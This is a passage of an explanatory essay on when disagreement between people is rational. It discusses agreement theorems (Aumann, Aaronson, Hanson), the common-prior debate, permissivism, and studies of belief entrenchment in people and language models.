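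Partners' answers were about 30 percentage points apart. Each pair had the same prior and the same evidence, so two Bayesians would have given identical answers throughout. Evdokimov and Garfagnini's regression estimates imply that a person with the median score on a short reasoning test expected a gap of only about 11 points. Excluding answers of exactly 50 percent, people assumed 39 percent of the time that their partner's answer was the same as their own. As evidence accumulated over the 30 draws, the actual gap grew by nearly five points in most versions of the experiment, while the gap people expected stayed about the same.

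The main cause seems to be that people react too weakly to evidence, and some much more weakly than others. If three more orange balls than purple have come up, Bayes' rule gives odds of 8 to 1 for the mostly orange urn, or 89 percent. In their *Online Appendix* (2025), Evdokimov and Garfagnini estimate that a new ball moved the average person about a quarter as far as it should have, measured in log odds. At that rate, the same draws would lead to an estimate of only about 63 percent. People with higher test scores reacted more strongly, so two honest people could see the same draws and reach quite different estimates.

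Carelessness probably explains some of the 30-point gap, since the stakes were a few dollars and random slips by either person tend to push two answers apart. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the pairs would have converged if they had seen each other's answers. But even in a task this simple, people were clearly unreliable at judging how far they were from someone else. It is worth asking Ruth and Sam each to state the other's current number, so that the other can correct it.

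### How many messages agreement takes

Ruth and Sam may have settled on a question and know each other's numbers, but not have talked for long enough. Aaronson at first expected this to be a good excuse for honest people. In a talk, *The Communication Cost of Agreement* (2004), he recalls conjecturing that two people might have to exchange nearly everything they know to agree even approximately. He then proved the opposite. Suppose two Bayesians with a common prior take turns stating their estimates, and want to be within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They need at most

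1/(δε²)

messages. To come within 10 points with a probability of 90 percent, they need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.1²), or 1,000. To come within one point with a probability of 99 percent, they may need as many as 1,000,000. At ten seconds a message, a thousand messages would take less than three hours and a million almost four months without a break.

Rough agreement takes far fewer messages. Aaronson says the world would be a remarkably different place if any two people could discuss future sea levels for an hour and come within 25 points of each other three times out of four. By the formula, 64 messages would be enough.

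The formula does not depend on how much the two people know, and the reason is in the proof. Suppose Ruth says 50 percent and Sam, after combining her estimate with his own information, is equally likely to say 40 or 60. His reply averages 50 percent, but its square averages (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26, while the square of Ruth's estimate is 0.25. The increase of 0.01 is the square of the 0.1 gap between their estimates.

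In general, if the next estimate differs from the last by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, the average square rises by more than δε². Since the square of a probability cannot exceed 1, this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times, however many relevant facts Ruth and Sam know. Aaronson proves a similar limit, with a larger constant, for people who say only whether their estimate is well above, well below or close to what a bystander would believe from the conversation so far.

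Most conversations should need far fewer messages than the limit allows. To get near it, Aaronson had to construct an artificial question where every message settles one difference and creates another of the same size. For ordinary questions, he says, the number of messages usually grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so ten times the precision adds a fixed number of messages.

Aaronson goes a little too far when he concludes in the talk that whenever two people disagree, there must be some reason besides a lack of time. Exact agreement can require them to exchange everything they know. The probability of 1 − δ is also calculated from their shared prior, so the theorem guarantees only that both expect at the start to end up close. If that prior is badly wrong, the true situation may be one of the rare ones in which they stay apart. But if Ruth and Sam have spent months telling each other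 their estimates and are still 40 points apart, lack of time is a poor explanation.

### People who cannot do the calculation

People may have time to talk and still be unable to work out what each other's words imply. To interpret Ruth's number exactly, Sam has to consider everything she might know and what she would have said in each case. If the relevant facts are the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states of the world.

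In Aaronson's procedure, each person estimates by sampling possible states at random instead of going through them all, and adds a little noise to each message so that small sampling errors do not change what it conveys. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could not tell the two people from perfect Bayesians. The amount of computation does not depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which equals a billion for agreement within 10 points with a probability of 90 percent. Aaronson calls the procedure "still not practical". According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), his result leaves open when people can reach agreement with a feasible amount of computation, and when the estimate they agree on is approximately correct.

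Perhaps, then, Ruth and Sam disagree because they have different evidence and neither can work out what the other's evidence implies. Hanson examined this possibility in his doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, and later published the result as *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003). A "Bayesian wannabe" gives the estimate that a Bayesian would give with the same information, plus an error, which can be any size and vary with the circumstances. Hanson assumes only that wannabes know they make errors and try to correct for any overall bias, so each thinks their own errors average out to zero.

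Suppose it is common knowledge between Ruth and Sam that his estimate is at least 20 points above hers. Across all the situations consistent with this common knowledge, both would be right on average without their errors, so his average error must be at least 20 points higher than hers. Each thinks their own average error is zero, so Sam concludes that Ruth's estimates are at least 20 points too low on average, and Ruth concludes that his are at least 20 points too high. They now disagree about each other's average error. Their information about this railway can't settle that, because the average covers all the situations and is the same whichever one they are in.

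Hanson compares this to a dispute between two people who approximate π as 3.14 and 22/7. Their difference does not come from evidence about the world, and either could remove it by calculating further. He concludes that lasting disagreements between such people are about computation or priors, not information. The disagreement can still be reasonable, since Sam may have good grounds for thinking that Ruth is usually too pessimistic. But more facts about the railway will not end it, and they would do better to look at how their earlier forecasts turned out.

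In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth built a theory of agreement on records of this kind, without assuming that the parties are fully rational or share a prior. In their example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss one patient a day, take turns stating the probability that the patient is ill, and learn the outcome afterwards. Each has to meet a condition called conversation calibration. If the doctor meets it, then on the days when the model said 70 percent and the doctor replied 40 percent, the patient turns out to be ill 40 percent of the time. If the true figure is 55 percent, the doctor has been giving the model's opinion too little weight. The condition applies separately to each round of the conversation and depends only on the last thing the other party said.

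If both parties meet this condition over a long enough series of days, they come within ε of each other in at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. Aaronson's bound is the same, and the reasoning is similar. If the model predicts 70 percent and the doctor is right to answer 40, the average squared error falls by 0.3², or 0.09. Every large gap reduces the error in this way, and the error cannot fall below zero, so the number of large gaps is limited. Bayesians with a correct prior always satisfy the condition, but far less capable reasoners can too. Collina and her co-authors give an efficient algorithm that makes any predictive model satisfy it approximately.

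This is more useful for assigning blame than Aumann's theorem, because one can check each party's calibration separately. If the doctor and the model keep disagreeing on a large share of days, the record will show which of them is miscalibrated, or whether both are. But this check requires many similar questions with known answers, and Ruth and Sam are arguing about one railway.

### Predicting which way the other will disagree

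Most agreement theorems describe how a conversation ends, and people who disagree can always say that theirs has not ended yet. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that at any point in a conversation between two people with a common prior, neither can publicly predict the direction in which the other will next disagree. The previous section used this result in the example of John and Mary guessing the age of a car.

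The proof is short. Let X be Sam's present estimate of some quantity, Y the estimate that Ruth will give later, and Z what Sam now expects Y to be. Suppose Sam tells Ruth that he expects her to come out below him, so that it is common knowledge that Z is less than X. Let S be the set of states that their common knowledge leaves open. As in the proof of Aumann's theorem, S consists of whole cells of Sam's present information and also of whole cells of Ruth's later information, so the averages of X and Y over S both equal the average of the quantity itself. Z is the average of Y over each of Sam's cells, so it has the same average too. This means that

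average of (Z − X) over S = 0.

But if Z were less than X everywhere in S, this average would be negative. Sam therefore cannot truthfully make the announcement.

The proof still works if Ruth learns something new before she replies, since Y is her estimate at that later time. This is an advantage over the earlier theorems, because a steady flow of new private information can prevent two people from ever converging.

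The prediction has to be public. If Sam has just read that the tunnels are finished, he can privately expect Ruth's next estimate to be lower than his. Once he tells her his estimate and that he expects hers to stay below it, a rational Ruth who trusts him would take this into account. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 percent, and Alice replies that it is 90. If both are rational and share a prior, she should expect his next answer to be 90 on average, though in a human conversation she would probably be pleased if he went up to 15.

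Suppose that Ruth and Sam's conversation about the railway goes as follows.

| Statement | Difference from the previous statement | Square of the difference | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: 30% | | | |
| Sam: 70% | +40 points | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Ruth: 35% | −35 points | 0.1225 | 0.2825 |
| Sam: 65% | +30 points | 0.0900 | 0.3725 |
| Ruth: 40% | −25 points | 0.0625 | 0.4350 |
| Sam: 65% | +25 points | 0.0625 | 0.4975 |

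Sam's opening 70 percent is fine, since Ruth had no way of knowing what he knew. But he could then have predicted, fairly safely, that she would answer below 70, and she could have predicted that he would reply above 35. They seem open-minded because each moves a little toward the other. But if they were rational and shared a prior, Sam's reply to Ruth's 35 percent should average 35 percent, so it should sometimes be lower.

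The direction of the replies is not conclusive, because the rule is about averages. A rational person may make many small moves one way and, rarely, a large one the other way. The size of the differences is also informative. After Ruth's opening 30 percent, the average of all later estimates must still be 0.3. The average of the squared estimates starts at 0.3², or 0.09, and cannot exceed 0.3, because the square of a probability is never larger than the probability. By Aaronson's argument about squares, the squared differences should therefore add up on average to at most 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, however long the conversation lasts.

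Ruth and Sam's total is already almost 0.50, but that alone is weak evidence, since a total that averages 0.21 could be this high up to 42 percent of the time. If they went on repeating 40 and 65 percent for another 60 statements, the total would be about 4.25, and a total that high would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's 2023 result implies that even this could be the start of an exchange between rational people with a common prior, but the calculation gives some idea of how unlikely that explanation becomes as the conversation goes on.

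Hanson thinks his result should be easier to test than earlier ones, though still "far from easy". Sam could write down what he expects Ruth to say next and show it to her before she answers. If his own estimate is 70 percent and he predicts that hers will be 40, one of the theorem's conditions has failed, even if the conversation has just begun. The test does not show which one. If Sam is right that Ruth never listens, his prediction is a sign of good judgement.

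### The Martingale Score

A similar rule applies to one person over time. If Ruth expects to give a claim a 40 percent probability tomorrow, she should give it 40 percent now. A rational agent's expected future belief equals its present belief, which is called the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to test whether language models follow the evidence when they reason through a question or mostly reinforce their first opinion.

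They compared the belief that a model expressed early in its reasoning, b, with the later change in that belief, Δb. They then fitted a line across many questions:

Δb = β₁ × b + β₀ + error.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. It should be close to zero if one cannot predict the changes from the starting beliefs. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80 percent gains, on average, six percentage points relative to one that starts at 20 percent. The published scores are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over many steps.

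The study by He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on questions from three domains. Some were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. In the third domain, the models read the abstracts and reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference and decided whether to accept them. Each model was tested separately with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to stick to its initial opinion. Because the models date from 2024 and 2025, the results may not hold for later ones.

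When the models reasoned step by step on their own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and domain. It averaged 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView, 0.086 for the conference papers and 0.037 for forecasting. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. Across all the experiments, the score averaged 0.072 with those instructions, 0.075 with none and 0.082 with instructions to stick to the initial opinion, with overlapping margins of error. Oddly, all three negative scores came from models told to stick to their initial opinion.

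He and colleagues also had two copies of a model debate each other from opposing sides. Most of the resulting scores were not statistically distinguishable from zero, including all 18 for forecasting. But 11 of the 18 scores for paper reviews were significantly positive, so debate does not reliably fix the problem.

In forecasting, higher Martingale Scores went with less accurate predictions. To measure accuracy, He and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. For models reasoning alone, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one above it. The researchers describe the link as causal, but they were comparing different models and instructions, and whatever makes a model forecast badly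 may also make it stick to its first opinion. They did not establish the link for conference papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are erratic. They could not test it on r/ChangeMyView, where there are no correct answers to compare with.

A positive score does not prove that a model reasons irrationally, because the martingale property holds only under the agent's own probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is too cautious at first, giving 60 percent to events that happen 80 percent of the time and 40 percent to events that happen 20 percent of the time. As good evidence comes in, the 60 percent forecasts will tend to rise and the 40 percent forecasts to fall. This produces a positive score even if the forecaster responds correctly to every piece of evidence. But these changes should also make the forecasts more accurate, so the score's link with poor accuracy counts against this explanation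 for the forecasting questions.

Errors in measuring the initial belief push the slope the other way. If a belief is accidentally recorded as too high, the next measurement will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have retreated. If such errors make up a tenth of the variation in recorded initial beliefs, they lower the score by about 0.1, as much as the highest average in any of the three domains. Purely random errors would therefore hide entrenchment, so the true effect could be larger than the published one.

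Systematic errors are more worrying. He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each step of the models' reasoning and rate the belief it expressed, because the probabilities that language models report themselves are often poorly calibrated. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with those of three other models (0.75 to 0.78) and two people (0.88 and 0.72), though each person rated only about 20 problems. But a high correlation shows only that the raters put the beliefs in a similar order. If they all rated a finished argument as more confident than its tentative opening, beliefs on both sides of 50 percent would seem to become more extreme, and the score would be positive even if the model's beliefs had not changed.

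## Checking whether the parties may rationally start from different assumptions

Suppose Ruth and Sam mean the same thing by "open on time", know each other's estimates, have talked for months, and are still 40 points apart. They may have started from different priors, which can keep even perfect Bayesians from agreeing. In that case their disagreement is a sign of irrationality only if rational people must share a prior.

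Much of what people call a prior is information. If Ruth thinks that large projects usually run late because she has read about dozens that did, she can tell Sam about them. Her prior is what she would believe without anything she had ever learned. In the comments on Hanson's blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a reader asked whether John's and Mary's impressions of the passing car were priors, and was told that priors don't come from experience. So Ruth and Sam should first tell each other what they have seen and read that bears on the question, however long ago, and attribute only the remaining difference to their priors.

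### The dispute among economists

The economist John Harsanyi thought that rational people could not start from different assumptions. In 1976, Aumann reported Harsanyi's argument that people with the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) stated the common prior as a formal assumption, which some economists call the Harsanyi doctrine.

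Harsanyi believed that a rational person can use only one set of probabilities in any given situation. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, mentions two of the criteria Harsanyi proposed for finding it, simplicity and the principle of indifference. The principle of indifference gives equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to think one more likely than another, but its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if a railway will open in one of the next ten years, counting this one, the chance that it opens this year is 50 percent if the possibilities are "this year" and "later", but 10 percent if each year is a separate possibility.

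Hédoin points out that even the odds of a lottery ticket depend on how far one trusts the lottery to be fair. He thinks the case for a single rational prior is weakest for events that people bring about. Suppose Ann has a sound rule for setting priors and wants to know whether a bank will fail. The answer depends on whether Bob and the other depositors withdraw their money, which in turn depends on what they expect. If Bob doesn't use Ann's rule, the rule will mislead her about what he will do. Such a rule gives good results only among people who believe the others are using it too.

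Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have personal utilities, or measures of how much they want things, but not personal probabilities. Most economists use the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which derives both from each person's own choices. According to Hédoin, Morris finds that most defences of the common prior are pragmatic. One is that economists could explain any behaviour if they could give people whatever priors fitted. But they could also do this by giving people whatever tastes fitted, and they let tastes differ.

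Someone who sees only Ruth's choices cannot tell whether she buys flood insurance because she thinks a flood is likely or because she would find one especially hard to bear. Expected utility is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities, so one can raise the probability of a flood, lower the stakes in proportion, and predict the same choices. One could therefore try to defend the common prior by describing people as sharing a prior and differing only in their utilities, which is always possible. Hanson considers this defense in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* and rejects it. One could just as well describe people as having different priors, and calling a flood unlikely does not mean the same as calling it unimportant.

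The economist Faruk Gul raised a more basic problem in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) when he asked what a prior is supposed to be. If there was a real time before Ruth and Sam learned anything, when each already had a full set of probabilities, nothing in Bayesian theory requires those probabilities to match. If there was no such time, they have only their current beliefs about the railway and about each other. The prior is then just a way of writing those beliefs down, and it is unclear what it means to call it common.

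Aumann replied in the same year. According to Hédoin, Aumann argued that the earlier stage can be purely hypothetical, like many of the situations that axioms describe. Aumann showed that people have a common prior if those with the same information have the same probabilities and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Hédoin objects that the first condition is already an informal statement of the common prior assumption, so the proof will persuade only those who accept that assumption. Aumann also wrote that he knew of no evidence or argument that people could hold different priors and know it. Hédoin answers that such people are easy to find, for instance among those who bet on sport. That example is weak because two people who bet against each other may have different information, enjoy the gamble, or overrate their own judgement.

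Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, tried to meet the kind of objection Gul raised by characterising versions of the common prior assumption for situations with no earlier stage. This may give the assumption a meaning, but it doesn't settle whether rational people have to satisfy it. Economists can reasonably adopt a common prior because it keeps their models disciplined, but that doesn't justify telling Sam that he is irrational.

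### Whether the evidence permits more than one opinion

Philosophers have had much the same dispute in different terms. Uniqueness is the thesis that a given body of evidence permits only one rational attitude towards any claim, and permissivism is the denial of that thesis. If uniqueness is true and Ruth and Sam share all their evidence, at least one of them has responded to it irrationally, though we cannot tell which from uniqueness alone. If permissivism is true, both may be rational.

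Richard Feldman defends uniqueness in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007). He imagines a detective who has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did, and who knows that only one of them is guilty. It would be unreasonable to pick one and believe him guilty. The detective should suspend judgement, and so should anyone else with the same evidence.

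In *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), Roger White argues that permissivism makes weighing the evidence pointless. Suppose the evidence permits Ruth to believe that the railway will open on time and equally permits her to believe that it won't. She could study the evidence for a week and form one of these beliefs, or take a pill that gives her one at random. Either way, the evidence would permit her belief, and White asks why she should expect studying to be more likely than the pill to lead her to the truth.

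Thomas Kelly's *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013) draws on William James's remark that we have two aims in forming beliefs, to gain truths and to avoid errors. Someone who cares more about gaining truths may reasonably believe something on evidence that leaves a more cautious person undecided. But this difference doesn't obviously account for Ruth and Sam's disagreement. Caution might keep Sam from saying flatly that the line will open on time, but it is hard to see how more caution would take him from 70 percent to 30. Kelly also describes two people who both expect the same candidate to win an election, one slightly more confidently than the other. Insisting that one of them must be irrational does seem excessive. But even if permissivists are right about that case, they still have to show that the permitted range stretches from 30 to 70 percent.

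Miriam Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) answers White most directly. People reason by standards, which determine what they conclude from a given body of evidence, and Schoenfield thinks more than one set of standards can be rational. But someone who reasons by one set does not see the others as equally good. Ruth thinks her own standards are likely to lead her to the truth, so she has a reason to study the evidence instead of taking the pill, which would give her a belief without using those standards.

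Schoenfield applies this to a worry of the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen had studied at Oxford and accepted the distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. He noticed that most of his contemporaries who had studied at Harvard rejected it, and he suspected that he would have too if he had gone there. Schoenfield thinks this need not trouble him if the arguments permit either conclusion, because he can keep trusting his own standards. If they permit only one, he has reason to worry that Oxford taught him to reason badly.

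This defence works only if Cohen may keep trusting his standards after learning how he got them. He did not choose between Oxford and Harvard by finding out which was right about meaning. Hanson turned this kind of concern about origins into a condition on rational priors.

### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, begins by observing that the way a belief arose can discredit it. If someone is convinced that fleas sing, and then learns that experimenters altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs, they should not keep that conviction. The same seems to hold for someone who is more optimistic than their sister only because they happened to inherit different genes.

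To reason about such origins, people have to think of their own prior as something that could have been different. Standard models leave no room for this, because they treat everyone's prior as fixed and known to all. Hanson therefore imagines each person at an earlier stage, before receiving a prior, with beliefs about the world and about which priors everyone will get. He calls these beliefs a pre-prior. Let q with the subscript i stand for the pre-prior of person i, and let p₁ to pₙ be the priors that n people receive. Person i is pre-rational if, for every event E,

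qᵢ(E, given p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

A person who started from their pre-prior and learned which priors everyone had received would therefore arrive at the probabilities in their own prior. Hanson does not assume that different people have the same pre-prior.

His main example is a pair of astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Call them Nora and Paul, and suppose that Nora's prior gives a finite universe a probability of 2/3 and Paul's gives it 1/3. Nature could have handed out these two priors the other way round. For Nora to be pre-rational, her pre-prior must satisfy

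q(finite, given the actual priors) = 2/3,

q(finite, given the priors swapped) = 1/3.

If Nora's pre-prior gives the two arrangements equal probability, Bayes' rule implies that she gives the actual one a chance of 2/3 if the universe is finite and 1/3 if it is infinite. She therefore has to believe that whatever gave her this prior depended on the size of the universe. For Paul, the same calculation gives 1/3 if the universe is finite and 2/3 if it is infinite. So besides disagreeing about the universe, they disagree about how they got their priors, which is the "origin dispute" in Hanson's title. If Nora instead thought that the size of the universe made no difference to which of them got which prior, her two conditional probabilities would be equal. Her prior and Paul's would then give the same probabilities for the size of the universe, contrary to the assumption.

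The condition also requires Nora to treat the two priors very differently. Once she has taken her own into account, she must believe that Paul's gives her no further information about the universe. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, written twelve years later, Hanson describes this attitude as the belief that "my prior had special origins."

Such a belief fits badly with what scientists know about how people come to differ. Under Mendel's rules, each child gets a random selection of a parent's genes, with the same odds for every sibling. Nobody is more likely to inherit a gene for optimism because optimism is warranted. Culture doesn't obviously favor accurate attitudes either. Children pick up attitudes from the adults around them, and Hanson sees little reason to think that some children are much better than others at choosing accurate ones. If some children do notice more, they have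 more information, which is not a difference in priors.

Strictly, Hanson proves only that pre-rational people with different priors must disagree about where those priors came from. Nora and Paul could both be pre-rational, each convinced that their own prior has the better origin. The rest of his case depends on how implausible that belief is. It is very implausible when the prior is a temperament or a hunch about the size of the universe, but less so when one person's background really might have attuned them to the subject in a way that the other's did not.

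### Objections to pre-rationality

In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of rational agents, discusses an objection to pre-rationality from Wei Dai, a computer engineer. In Dai's example, a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether to build a robot that gives heads a probability of 2/3 on other coins or one that gives it 1/3. To be pre-rational, a robot with the 2/3 prior would have to believe that other coins are more likely to land heads when the programmer's toss leads to that prior, and there is no reason to believe that. Dai concludes that the condition amounts to believing that a rational process created you, which may be false.

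Hanson replied that the condition is about taking account of the information in how one was created, and has little to do with whether one's creator was rational. On this reading the example supports him, because the robot knows that its opinion about coins came from a toss unrelated to them, and that ought to worry it. Demski agrees that something is wrong with the robot even though it violates no law of probability.

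Dai also complains that Hanson doesn't explain what the robot should do about it. If the robot asks itself how often coins land heads, its answer is still 2/3, so it finds nothing to correct. Hanson replied that it is too much to ask for a complete method of becoming rational from any starting point, and that he was offering one more constraint to add to the known ones. Demski thinks this misreads Dai, who was asking about one particular robot that already satisfies all the usual rules. He compares Hanson's paper to John Nash's first paper on equilibrium in games, which also didn't explain how players would find an equilibrium. Nobody should have demanded that of Nash at the start, but Demski would count it against the condition if nobody ever explains how agents become pre-rational.

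He also asks why a pre-prior should have any authority. Ruth has never been without a prior, so no pre-prior is among her actual beliefs. Most people would say that if a madman had brought them up, they would now have mad, false beliefs. Taken literally, the condition rules out this judgment, because it requires them to regard any prior they might have received as right in the circumstances in which they would have received it. The condition is more plausible for priors with comparable origins, such as those of two sisters or two students from different universities.

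When a person finds that chance set their prior, the natural remedy is to move towards the average. A reader commenting on Demski's post doubts that this would help. Suppose everyone is born with priors fixed by rolls of a die, so that a roll of 4 gives a claim a probability of 0.4. The average is 0.35, but the reader sees no point in exchanging one meaningless number for another that also comes from dice. Another reader replies that averaging removes noise. This is correct if the rolls have nothing to do with the truth of the claim, because a person who moves to 0.35 then lowers their expected squared error by the variance of the rolls, which is about 0.03. That gain is modest compared with the expected squared error of 0.25 from always saying 50 percent, and the average still contains no knowledge of the subject. But Ruth and Sam have a reason to move closer if only chance separates them,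 even when neither can show that the other is wrong.

Demski notes that averaging beliefs with someone seems reasonable when you differ only because of genetic luck, but averaging values does not, and the line between beliefs and values is not always sharp. An argument that would settle a dispute about the railway's opening date may therefore not settle one about whether the railway is worth its cost.

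### Whether shared evidence removes the difference

Enough evidence can bring people with different priors close to agreement if they agree on how reliable the evidence is. Suppose Nora and Paul both know that each new measurement points the right way 75 percent of the time. A measurement pointing to a finite universe then multiplies the odds of one by three, and a measurement pointing to an infinite universe divides them by three. Nora starts at odds of 2 to 1 for a finite universe and Paul at 1 to 2. Once the measurements pointing to a finite universe outnumber the others by five, the odds have grown 243-fold, which puts Nora at 99.8 percent and Paul at 99.2. The gap between them has shrunk from 33 points to less than one.

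Savage concluded in 1954 that Bayesians who do not rule out the truth at the start will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative. In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a result often called the merging of opinions. If two people agree about which events have a probability of zero, their predictions of future observations converge as they share more observations.

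People can disagree about things other than future observations. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) accept the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins but show that two Bayesians' beliefs can remain far apart forever. Nora and Paul may come to agree that 75 percent of all measurements point to a finite universe but disagree about what that means, because neither is certain how reliable the measurements are.

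An earlier version, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, has the simplest formula. Let π be a person's prior probability that the universe is finite, and ρ the share of measurements that point to finite in the long run. The person does not know how often measurements are right. Their uncertainty about this is a probability density for each case, f_F if the universe is finite and f_I if it is infinite. After infinitely many measurements, their probability that the universe is finite is

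1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × R(ρ)), where R(ρ) = f_I(1 − ρ) / f_F(ρ).

The likelihood ratio R(ρ) measures how much better the observed share fits an infinite universe than a finite one. If a person is certain that measurements are right more often than not, R is either zero or infinite, so their prior π no longer affects the result and they become sure of the answer. But if they give every level of reliability some probability density, however small, R is always finite and above zero, so their final opinion still depends on their prior.

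A slight doubt about how reliable measurements are can have a large effect, as a numerical case built on an example in both versions shows. Suppose Nora is 99 percent sure that measurements are right about 75 percent of the time, give or take half a point. Paul is 99 percent sure that the figure is about 77 percent, with the same margin. Each spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over every reliability from 0 to 100 percent. If 75 percent of measurements indicate a finite universe, Nora's R is about 1/10,000, and she ends up virtually certain that the universe is finite. That result falls outside the range Paul expected in either kind of universe, so his R is 1 and he stays at his prior of 1/3.

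| Long-run share pointing to finite | Nora's final probability of finite | Paul's final probability of finite | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 67% | nearly 100% | 33 points |
| 75% | nearly 100% | 33% | 67 points |
| 60% | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| 25% | nearly 0% | 33% | 33 points |
| 23% | 67% | nearly 0% | 67 points |

Wherever the share settles, Nora and Paul finish at least about 33 points apart, which is no closer than they started. Both can foresee this, since Nora is 99 percent sure that she will learn the truth and that Paul will be left with his prior, and Paul expects the reverse. Shared evidence can even create a disagreement. If both had begun at 50 percent and the share had settled at 75, Nora would be nearly certain and Paul would still be at 50.

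Nora and Paul would have agreed if each had been completely certain of their figure for reliability. If 60 percent of a million measurements had then pointed to a finite universe, Nora would have attributed the shortfall from her 75 percent to bad luck, Paul would have done the same with his 77, and both would have become sure that the universe was finite. Acemoglu and colleagues find this kind of agreement unattractive because it depends on never questioning an assumption that the evidence has plainly refuted. They imagine a university president who knows only that a certain journal publishes exceptional work. The president would think well of a candidate for promotion with three papers in it and better of one with five, but would begin to doubt the journal if a candidate had 2,000.

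They see similar reasoning in real disputes. Before the Iraq War, experts with access to the same data disagreed about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Those who believed it did presumably took contrary reports from inspectors as evidence that the inspectors' reports were biased. These experts may have been stubborn, but a Bayesian who started out confident enough that the weapons existed and doubtful enough about the inspectors would have done the same.

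The result has limits that matter when someone uses it to excuse a disagreement. It depends on how people's doubts about reliability are distributed. If they consider reliabilities far from the one they expect as improbable as a normal distribution would make them, they still end up agreeing. They don't when the distribution has thicker tails, as Nora's and Paul's do. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the doubts are small enough, the two people's opinions will be close for a long time before they diverge. Telling a share of 75 percent from one of 77 takes thousands of measurements, so after a few dozen Nora and Paul would reason much as if they had no doubts. In the model, they also learn only from the measurements and don't treat each other's opinions as evidence. And since the model assumes that they start with different priors and different views of the measurements, it cannot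 show that rational people may start that way.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is still useful for judging a dispute. If Ruth and Sam had watched the same railway for years and still made very different forecasts of how many trains would run late next month, different priors would be a poor explanation. They would be a better explanation if the disagreement were about something the record reflects only indirectly, such as whether bad management causes the delays.

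### Asking where a prior came from

When two parties still disagree after sharing their evidence, it is most useful to ask each how they arrived at their starting assumptions, and whether the other could accept that as support for those assumptions. Suppose Ruth says that she came to expect delays over ten years of planning railways, while Sam says that he has always been an optimist, like his father. Sam can accept that ten years of planning railways would teach someone about delays. Much of what seemed to be Ruth's prior was therefore information, and Sam should move towards her view unless he has some other reason not to.

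Often the parties' answers give no reason to favour either side. Cohen could say that he studied at Oxford, and his opponents that they studied at Harvard, but neither fact makes one side more likely to be right about meaning. If Hanson is right, both sides should become less confident. A permissivist such as Schoenfield would let them keep their views. An outsider who has not settled whether Hanson or Schoenfield is right cannot conclude that either side is irrational, and certainly has no grounds for blaming one more than the other.

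Some people can explain the origin of their belief in a way that favours them, but only if one already shares their view. A believer may say that God guides people to the true faith, which would be an excellent origin for a belief. An atheist may say that believers absorbed their faith in childhood, while atheists had to reason their way out of it. Both can be pre-rational in Hanson's sense, but neither can use their explanation to persuade the other. They now disagree about the origins of their beliefs, and that may be easier to make progress on because how people acquire and lose religious beliefs is partly documented.

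Most people can describe their own background in a flattering way, and someone with a self-favouring prior will find that description convincing. One safeguard is to describe both backgrounds to someone who knows the subject but has not been told which opinion goes with which, and ask whose starting point they would trust. Ruth's ten years of planning railways would probably pass this test. If she had said only that she was more realistic than Sam, the test could not be applied, because she would have given no background to describe.

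## Checking whether each side has reason to doubt the other's judgement

Two people with the same prior can keep disagreeing if one of them thinks the other may reason badly. Bob can use Carly's opinion to infer what evidence she has seen only if he knows how she forms opinions from evidence. If he has good grounds for doubting her judgement, refusing to change his mind isn't a sign of irrationality, though nearly everyone in a long dispute thinks they have good grounds for doubting the other side.

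### What the theorem takes for granted

Popular summaries of the theorem mention a common prior and common knowledge of the two opinions. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that the proof needs four more things to be common knowledge:

1. which prior the two people share;
2. that each of them updates by Bayes' rule;
3. that whenever one of them knows something, that person also knows that they know it;
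4. that neither has updated on anything false.

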